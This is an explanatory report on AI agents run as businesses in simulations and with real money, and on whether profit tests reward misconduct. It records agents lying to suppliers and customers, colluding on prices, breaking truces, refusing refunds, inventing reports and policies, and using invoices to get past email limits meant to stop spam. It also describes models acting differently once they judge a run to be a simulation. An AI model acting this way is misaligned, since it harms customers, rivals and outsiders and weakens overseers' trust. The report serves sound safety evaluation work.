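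Hu and colleagues propose letting the model cheat during training but containing what it learns from cheating. When a monitor catches an attempt to cheat, training changes only a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

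Another approach is to reward good conduct directly. OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The models improved on dozens of separate measures of good behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't corrupt models by its nature, and a tester who scores honesty as well as money could get a different sort of agent. (Some of the improvement might itself be reward-seeking, since a model that knows what graders like will do well on tests of good behaviour.)

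The pressure also remains when the model isn't retrained. In his dissertation, Pan describes GPT-4 agents that wrote posts for Twitter, saw which ones did better, and used that to revise the next batch. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. Competition between four such agents had the same effect, and an instruction to avoid toxic posts didn't prevent it. An agent running a shop for several months would get this kind of feedback with every sale.

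## How agents told to maximise profit behave in simulated businesses

A developer can see how pursuing profit affects a model's conduct, without training the model on profit, by giving a finished model a business and telling it to make money. Andon Labs has done this with more than 60 models in Vending-Bench 2, its vending-machine simulation. The logs of such runs are the best evidence on premise 4 outside the training experiments.

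### How the simulation works

An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and it has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

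Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one. Even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go bankrupt, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. These were the top five models on the leaderboard of Andon Labs in September 2026:

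| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Astra's lead is larger than the margin of error, while the two Claude models are effectively tied. Astra multiplied its money by 31 in a year, more than the tenfold return Suleyman asks for, but its profit was about $41 a day. One vending machine can use only a limited amount of capital, so an agent that started with $100,000 would have to find another business for most of it.

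According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and buy their stock cheaply by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents, usually four, run machines at the same location and sell to the same customers. Each agent can see its rivals' prices and stock, email them one at a time, and send them money or products, but is still scored individually. Competition makes the business much harder. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models in both versions and found that they made an average profit of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when working alone.

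### What the agents were told

According to the published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, the agent's employer will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" after a year. The instructions neither encourage nor forbid lying or collusion. Li and colleagues searched the stored instructions for their Arena runs, most of which were machine-readable, and found no rule about conduct.

The wording of the instructions has varied between tests. When Andon Labs compared Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which a model could reasonably take as a hint. In the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on Anthropic's published safety report for that model. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one test than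 across several.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an Arena test with almost no enforcement. Agents could complain to management by email, but every complaint got the same automated reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing else happened. A cheated supplier in a simulation can't sue either. The test therefore clearly meets Premise 4's condition that testers rarely catch misconduct. If cheating gives agents a general advantage, that advantage should appear in these simulations.

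### Conduct from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in early 2026, partly through dishonesty. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, misled suppliers about its past purchases, and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. Andon Labs adds that these models used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

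Opus 4.8 kept only the price-fixing. In one run, it accepted a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later threatened a competitor with a price war for charging less than the agreed amount. When it turned down a cartel, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains, whereas Opus 4.8 wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Its behaviour resembles that of o3, which mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If a model behaves well only because it might be caught, its good conduct may not last long in a business where nobody is checking.

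Claude Fable 5 was partly a return to the earlier models. It lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could control. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. (GPT-5.5 had joined cartels in an earlier test.)

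Five runs is very few, so Andon Labs ran a related business simulation 24 times. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

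Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still moved towards it by proposing price floors and a division of products. This matters for the word "legally" in Suleyman's 2026 test, because these models planned to break the law even though they knew it. An explicit instruction might work better than background knowledge. TechRepublic mentions a separate benchmark in which a plain rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

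Opus 5 invented rival quotes. It also set up a wholesale business without being told to and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both reports could be accurate, since Anthropic used its own standard audits, while Andon Labs gave the model a profit target and rivals. But a buyer who read only the audit would have had little warning of how the model treats suppliers.

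Over the Arena runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both of Kimi's competitors undercut it. This was dishonest towards Kimi but probably good for the customers, who got cheaper drinks. The number of broken truces measures how far other agents can trust a model, not how much it harms the public.

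Refunds are simpler, because the customer clearly loses when an agent ignores a valid complaint. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol was not a model of good conduct in every respect, since it suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. (Both TechRepublic and Vending Times give $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, this is the model's average when working alone.)

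### A count of 2,583 emails

Individual examples of misconduct don't show how common it is, so Li and colleagues examined every email that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs. In these runs, 13 models operated 79 businesses. Three of the researchers are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one, Petersson, is at Andon Labs.

They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or open or tacit collusion on retail prices, whether or not the sender acted on it. Cutting prices didn't count, and neither did pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum. They classified the emails in three steps:

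1. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted each email by its content without knowing which models had sent and received it.
2. The same model picked out factual claims, such as a statement that the sender had already paid, and a program checked them against the simulation's records.
3. The model then read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before the email, looking for signs of an intention to mislead.

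This process marked 325 of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, or 12.6%. Every run contained some, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails and collusion about 21%. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. They varied much more between versions from the same company than between company averages, so a company's name is a poor predictor of how its next model will behave. The abrupt changes from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 fit this pattern.

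The overall rate doesn't depend much on the judge. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with a Gemini and a GPT model, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges agreed on 7.4% of the emails. The true figure could also be higher than 12.6%, because in a sample of 50 emails labelled by one of the researchers, the classifier caught only four of the seven misaligned ones. (Sonnet 4.6 does not seem to have favoured itself, since it had the 38.1% rate.)

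### Lies and careless mistakes

Most of the false claims were about something the sender said it had done, usually paying a rival or sending it products. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records. In 73% of these cases, it had looked at the records within the simulated day before making the claim. No tool listed past transfers of products, so an agent could check those only against its own notes.

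The agents' reasoning gave little sign that they knew these claims were false. Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the main judge found no intention to deceive in any of them. The other two judges found four and five cases among slightly fewer emails. For collusion, manipulation and threats, the main judge confirmed the intention in 33 of 87 emails. These are minimum figures because summaries leave things out. Another 69 emails looked innocent, but the reasoning behind them showed that the sender knew it was misleading someone.

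Li and colleagues argue that confusion doesn't explain all of this. Agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with only 32% of those in neutral emails, so they were able to carry out what they proposed. But the misaligned emails contained only 58 such promises, and keeping a promise shows little about whether a different statement, such as one about a past payment, was a lie or a mistake.

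The 12.6% rate probably reflects a lot of carelessness and a smaller amount of deliberate misconduct. Without the false claims, it falls to 4.4%, though 17 of the 20 runs still contain at least one email counted in that lower rate. A rival waiting for a payment is no better off if the false claim was careless. But whether false claims are careless or deliberate matters for selection, because a developer can't assume that the agents which make many of them are the ones that have found lying profitable.

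Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School worked with Harper Jung and Andon Labs to study 20 models in the same simulation, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Some models worked alone and others in groups of four. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, and made up company policies to avoid handling returns. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member caught another charging less than the agreed price and called it a "declaration of war". Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately to make money.

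The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Soltes was talking about refunds and collusion, and collusion is where Li and colleagues most often found intent in the reasoning. The false claims they found were mostly about payments and deliveries between rivals. Both studies also draw on the same collection of Arena runs, one by examining selected cases and the other by counting, so their evidence overlaps and neither independently confirms the other.

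The agents Soltes and Jung studied paid a fee for the text they generated, which made thinking an expense. At first they weighed refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly. Opus 5 likewise reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing. Charging for computing helps testers judge whether an agent can fund itself, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop thinking about anyone who can't affect its balance.

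### When agents misbehaved

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions under which misaligned emails were more likely. When at least one of a rival's last five emails was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. When stock was low, they were 1.58 times as high. Either increase in odds is equivalent to going from a 12% chance to about 18%. These are correlations, and the one with low stock is weaker because it shrank and lost statistical significance when other models judged the emails.

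Low stock was associated with manipulation, such as false urgency, but not with false claims. This looks more like pressure tactics than carelessness, since an agent with an empty machine needs something from its rivals, though few of the emails involved manipulation. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but only 196 emails had enough data to test this.

Misconduct fell over the year, although the researchers had expected it to increase towards the end, when an agent has little future business left to protect. The odds of a misaligned email dropped by about 10% every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. This is evidence against the worry that an agent close to its deadline in the modern Turing test would stop protecting its reputation. It isn't conclusive, because the agents may have run out of reasons to write to each other about prices, and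 none of them expected to leave with a million dollars.

### Does misconduct earn more?

Premise 4 also requires the misconduct to raise the agents' scores.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had nothing to do with honesty, although it seems to be the clearest case of a trade-off because it behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also left its machine mostly empty, charged too much for Coke, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, probably because it then ran out of memory less often. Anthropic had also dropped the business training, so the fact that Opus 4.8 was both less skilled and less dishonest doesn't show that honesty reduced its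 profits.

Bargaining is the exception, because a lie there could plausibly be worth a lot. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes to get suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In a hypothetical case, an agent that buys 5,000 cans a year at 50 cents instead of $1 saves $2,500. Nobody has shown how much of Opus 4.7's discount came from lying and how much from persistence. Lying is not the only way to do well, since GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers and still beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. In some of the newest models, lying to suppliers has outlasted price-fixing.

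Ignoring refunds saves very little. Sol's $655 comes to about $109 per run, in a business where these models earn thousands of dollars a year, and a difference that small would rarely change which model a developer picked. Sol's win shows that an agent can afford to treat customers properly, but it provides almost no evidence about the more valuable kinds of cheating.

Each member of a cartel can gain by cheating on the others. Suppose two agents each run a machine selling the same drink, which costs them $1. Their 100 customers choose the cheaper machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If both agents charge an agreed $2, each makes $50. If one quietly drops its price to $1.90, it gets every customer and makes $90, while its partner makes nothing. This is roughly what happened to the Bay Street Triumvirate. A cartel that holds raises its members' balances, but it also raises their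 rivals'. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five Arena runs and finished behind both of its opponents.

In the email study, Li and colleagues ranked 12 models by how much they earned working alone and compared this ranking with how often each model sent misaligned emails in the Arena. The correlation was −0.07, practically zero. Stronger models were also no more likely to direct misconduct at weaker ones.

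This comparison is the one that matters to a developer choosing among finished models, and the more profitable of these 12 didn't misbehave more. But the sample is small enough that the result is compatible with a real correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. The study also left out emails to suppliers and customers, so it didn't count invented quotes or refused refunds. It is strong evidence against the idea that better business agents generally treat their rivals worse, but much weaker evidence about whether they lie to their suppliers.

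Training can reinforce a lie that saves $500 in one attempt, even if the most dishonest models are bad at business overall. To measure how much lying raises profit, a tester would need to run the same model many times and compare the attempts in which it lied with those in which it didn't, or block the lies and see how far the balance falls. Until someone does that for supplier negotiations, premise 4 is only partly supported. Some kinds of misconduct probably raise profit, while others add little or reduce it, and the worst-behaved models have not consistently earned the most so far, even with almost no enforcement.

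### Do models behave differently in a simulation?

The models often realise that the business isn't real, which weakens all of this evidence. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 described price coordination as something "the sim" allowed.

Defenders of the models compare this to playing a game. An honest person can lie in the board game Diplomacy, where the rules allow betrayal, and still be trustworthy outside it. If a model ignores a refund request because it has correctly worked out that no customer exists, it hasn't harmed anybody, and we learn little about how it would treat a real customer.

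The usual answer is that Diplomacy players have all agreed to the deception, while nobody told these agents that lying was part of the exercise. Plenty of people would refuse to cheat a pretend customer even if they were scored only on money. Petersson raises the further difficulty that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. An agent sees both as emails and bank balances. If it behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation, it will also behave badly in any real business it mistakes for one.

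Fable 5's conduct doesn't fit well with the defence that it was only playing a game. It refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, even though the insurer, like the customers, was simulated. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that would be easy to detect rather than misconduct that would do more harm. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that developers train models to refuse well-known crimes but give less attention to bluffing in negotiations.

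Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because the designers might have programmed in a punishment for it. These results could therefore either exaggerate or understate how badly a model would behave in a real shop. Andon Labs' real businesses provide a partial check, though real shops differ from simulated ones in many ways besides having real customers. A more direct test would remove the clues that reveal the simulation from half of the runs, change nothing else, and compare how many refunds the agents pay in each half.

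## What agents have done with real money

Premise 5 is that a profit-seeking test with real funds affects people outside the test. Since 2025, several companies have given agents money and told them to run real businesses. These tests have affected outsiders, mostly through spam. The agents have done poorly at making a profit, which is the ability that worries safety evaluators.

### Project Vend

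In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic called the shop a good preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources", which is nearly the definition of resource acquisition.

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging platform Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff refilled the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

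Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, a craze in the office, for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

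For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around 1 April it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. It then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended within about a day, and Anthropic never worked out what triggered it. Nobody came to harm, but an agent in the modern Turing test would run for months with far more money.

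Anthropic blamed some of the bad trading on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too quick to grant requests. It suggested better instructions and tools, and in the longer term perhaps reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. The selection argument is an objection to this kind of training, although Anthropic proposed it to produce a competent shop manager. Anthropic also warned that criminals could use such agents to finance their activities, and that more capable AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight".

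### Seven vending machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) gives the machines' total sales as a little over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

The agents made the business decisions, but a person had to complete each purchase, which saved a good deal of money. One agent held a happy hour with everything priced at $1 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for that amount. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own estimate, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. In another case, customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded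 an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. They got no laptops because a person had to place the order.

Some of the agents also lied, though seldom to make money. One running on GPT-5 described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept claiming to have it when questioned, though it had no such tool. Another, running on a small open model, invented a four-person pricing team and named its members. When an employee asked for the latest safety inspection report, the same model invented the findings and a link to the document. Inventing an inspection is fairly harmless for a vending machine, but it could get someone hurt in a restaurant.

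Andon Labs writes that practically all the deception it found was of this type, with the agent making something up to please a customer. This complicates premise 4. Inventing a pricing team doesn't sell more drinks, so selecting agents for profit wouldn't favour this sort of lie. It would also tend to weed out agents that give customers whatever they ask for. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped for much the same reason. The risk is that selection goes too far and produces an agent that refuses refunds as well as giveaways.

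Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as most businesses do, but none refused maintenance or shutdown or tried to collect sensitive information. One agent, which acted as chief executive over two others, wrote a lot about its "empire" but took no steps to build one. These findings are reassuring about those agents but are weaker evidence about more capable ones, because the agents tested were bad at business and Andon Labs could check almost every conversation they had with customers.

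The vending machines later did better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the one at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement, adds that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. Both claims come from a company that has a stake in AI-run businesses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions another machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. Still, if Petersson is right, agents went from selling tungsten at a loss to running a profitable business in less than a year.

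### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs put one agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm.

The shop's agent, Luna, received $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. According to Komando.com's episode *World's first AI store manager*, it signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. By September, the shop had "no customers" and was "losing money fast", according to a Slashdot headline. The café was also losing money. technews cites high rents and wages, and reports that Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable because each more capable model has run them noticeably better.

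Luna and the modern Turing test both involve $100,000, but a shop with rent to pay is a poor way to multiply money by ten, so Luna's losses are limited evidence of how an agent would do on the test. An agent taking Suleyman's test could sell online and have the supplier ship the goods.

Reports on the café differ sharply. PYMNTS (2026) titled its article *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, but three days earlier Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was driving the café out of business. Andon Labs had signed the lease and given the agent, Mona, a budget of $21,000 and what PYMNTS calls "full operational authority". Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details.

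Mona did much of this well. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. People made the coffee and got their instructions from Mona on Slack. But in roughly its first four weeks, the café had sales of only $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on setting up. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona loses track of old orders once they no longer fit into the text the model can take in at one time.

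Premise 5 also applies to the staff of these businesses. They depend on a manager that may spend its whole budget without noticing, which would be a problem even if the manager treated them kindly.

### Trials with almost no rules

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents more freedom. Its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a one-day trial in which the agent had $350, full control of a computer, and an existing phone app with 61 users. The agent was told to grow the business as much as possible.

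Websites' bot defences blocked most of the agent's attempts at marketing, and it couldn't log in properly to the advertising platforms. It sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to test the app. It then spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 paid testers, which would raise the user count, and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app, in effect using the business's money to pay for its own sales. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The day ended with five more users and no new revenue.

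Bottleneck Labs reports that its agent's conduct got worse as the deadline approached, whereas misconduct fell over the year in Li and colleagues' simulated businesses. Bottleneck Labs' single run is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' 20, but its one-day deadline put more pressure on the agent than their one-year deadline did. The few months allowed in Suleyman's test fall in between.

Logs from the company's later trial, with seven agents, show how $12,431 of unwanted invoices came about. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of public software projects, and emailed so many project owners that it hit its email provider's limit. It paid for another email service, which soon blocked it too. Its payment processor, Stripe, emails invoices to customers, so the agent issued 50 of them, for $49 to $599 each. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice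 was too aggressive and concluded that this was "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, also used invoices to get around its email limit. It had already collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum, and one of the job seekers complained of getting about three emails a day.

The invoices are more worrying than the spam because two agents independently found a way past the email limits that other companies use to prevent exactly this behaviour. The agents recognised that one strategy was failing and switched to another, though not very cleverly. METR includes this ability in its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

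The agents still did very badly at business. According to Bottleneck Labs, the seven agents' advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and their businesses had 11 genuine visitors. Nearly every agent chose to stay paused for most of the three days, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. The misconduct earned nothing, which counts against premise 4, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, so we don't know whether any recipients would have paid.

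### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent could also create other agents to share the work.

Besides the ban on approaching strangers, Faisal lists rules requiring the agents to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The rules also prohibited human help, but the agents sent some tasks to a person, and Astra filed 21 requests for help.

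These are the results after 77 hours, from Andon Labs:

| Model | Sales | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

Altogether the 15 businesses took in $826 and lost $2,742, or about 18% of their capital. The losses don't include the cost of computing.

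Astra came first by being cautious. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Neon was the most independent of the three and the least honest. It entered made-up birth dates and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

This misconduct is mild compared with that of the Bottleneck Labs agents. The ban on approaching strangers probably helped a lot, since all 12 sales came through Google advertisements, but the two trials also used different models.

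Fable came closest to running a real business. Its most expensive failure, a shop for same-day funeral programmes, took in $338 from two sales and still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Its main trouble was that few people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. The difference can be put in dollars. Fable's average sale was worth about $63, so it could afford to pay

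- at 1.7%: $63 × 0.017 ≈ $1.08 per click
- at 4%: $63 × 0.04 ≈ $2.54 per click

before counting any other cost. If the same clicks had led to sales at the human rate, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 instead of $698. They spent about $1,710, so they would nearly have broken even. This assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, and 11 sales are too few to measure a rate precisely. But it does suggest that the best agents are a moderate improvement in salesmanship away from covering their costs, as long as someone else pays for the computing.

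Suleyman's test would last three months, about 28 times as long as the 77 hours here. Seventy-seven hours is too short for a factory to make a product or for customers to come back, and an advertising campaign that would become profitable in its third week would appear only as a loss. Agents may therefore be better at business than these results suggest.

Suleyman's test is also harder because the agent has to find far more customers with the larger stake, and a longer run gives it more chances to forget what it has ordered. The larger stake also raises the possible damage. A business in Make Me a Million-Bench could lose at most its $1,000 without going into debt, but an agent with $100,000 can sign leases and hire people.

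### Agents that have to pay for themselves

No agent in these trials had to pay for its own computing to keep running. Such a requirement would be the clearest case of selection by money, because the agents that earned enough would keep running and the rest would stop, without any developer having to compare scores or choose a winner.

Bottleneck Labs' accounts show how hard this would be at present. The seven agents spent about $360 on their businesses and used about $2,800 of computing. The computing cost $400 per agent over three days, or around $133 a day, far more than the $20 a day in the earlier example of self-funding copies. An average agent paying for its own computing from $300 would have run out of money on the third day. Computing for the one-day trial apparently cost even more per day, since the company put its loss at $447 and only $99.50 came out of the agent's balance.

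An agent that pays for its computing can also save money by doing nothing. As long as hardly any agents can earn money, the ones that last longest will be those that pause a lot, and dishonesty won't help them much. Once some agents earn more than they cost to run, the survivors will be the ones that bring in money, whether or not anyone has read the logs to see how they got it.

People have started to publicly promote AI-run businesses of this sort, promising much more than they have shown. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI operator with $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. The rules, which are stricter than Suleyman's one-line instructions, forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending that a person runs the business. By the end of the second day, the business had received 24 visitors and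 no money. It hadn't spent anything either, so someone else was evidently paying for the computing.

Running Unattended's main product is a $39 guide to running an AI business the same way, and it would have to sell 257 copies to reach the target. According to the operator's log, another AI-run business with a similar product still had no revenue after about 200 days. After two days, it is too early to judge Running Unattended, but so far it has shown only that an agent can put up a website, open a checkout and keep honest accounts.

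Andon Labs' plans are more serious. In September 2026 it opened Pion, the platform behind its own AI-run businesses, to people on a waiting list. They can hand an existing business or a new idea to an agent with email, a phone, a bank account and a browser. According to technews, Andon Labs wants to learn when AI will be able to acquire resources on its own in the real world, and needs more kinds of business than it can run itself. It accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

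Pion's agents don't have to be self-funding for selection to take place, since their owners may simply close the ones that lose money.

### How near the test is to being passed

No agent has made close to a million dollars. The total sales of Andon Labs' seven vending machines up to August 2025 were less than 2% of the $900,000 gain that Suleyman asks for, and most of that revenue was not profit. Vending machines are the only real businesses that agents have reportedly run at a profit. Success in simulation hasn't yet carried over to real customers. GPT-6 Astra topped the leaderboard in Andon Labs' simulation, but its successor sold nothing in three days of real trading.

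The seven businesses in the Bottleneck Labs trial and the 15 in Make Me a Million-Bench all lost money. This is good evidence that AI systems can't currently support themselves by honest trade, since an agent that can't cover its advertising costs can't cover its computing costs as well. But the results don't rule out a success rate of one in ten. If each business had the same independent chance *p* of making a profit, the probability of 22 losses would be (1 − *p*)²², which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 13%. At a success rate of one in ten, someone who started a thousand such businesses would end up with about a hundred profitable ones.

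Some of the losses also came from renting a shop in San Francisco and offering easy refunds, which a rogue AI would avoid. This is only weak evidence that a rogue AI would do better, because the Bottleneck Labs agents had neither cost and still earned nothing. But those agents had only three days and were idle for most of that time.

Bot detection, limits on email, identity checks, poor memory and bad judgement held these agents back. An agent would have to overcome most of these obstacles to make a million dollars in a few months with little help, and an AI trying to pay for its own copies would face the same ones. If anything, then, the way these agents failed supports the claim about what success would mean. Their losses don't weaken it, because it is about an agent nobody has built yet.

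## Whether such tests can be run safely

Today's agents lose money, so testers' mistakes still do fairly little harm. But a test for whether an agent can make a million dollars also has to be safe when an agent passes. People were arguing about this before Suleyman proposed his test.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself. It gave the model the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and checked whether it could turn a small amount of money into more. This was a sort of small profit-seeking test, disclosed four months before Suleyman's article.

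Critics online were alarmed that a model which might be able to escape was given money and a server to see whether it would. They thought such a test could end well only if the model failed, because a model that succeeded would already be loose. One compared it to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to find out whether it spreads. The model had also dealt with a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit who didn't know about the experiment.

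The evaluators replied that the model had never been free to act on its own. Beth Barnes, who led the tests, wrote that ARC used a controlled environment and involved researchers in anything that could be dangerous, but also called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". A researcher passed each message to the TaskRabbit worker by hand and would have taken over if the model had written something likely to distress the worker.

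ARC's main defence was that releasing the model untested would be riskier than testing it. Its head, Paul Christiano, argued in an online comment reported by Ars Technica that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release. He thought people were in more danger from underestimating models than from an accident during testing. Other defenders said that OpenAI's staff and customers had already been using GPT-4 with less supervision than ARC provided.

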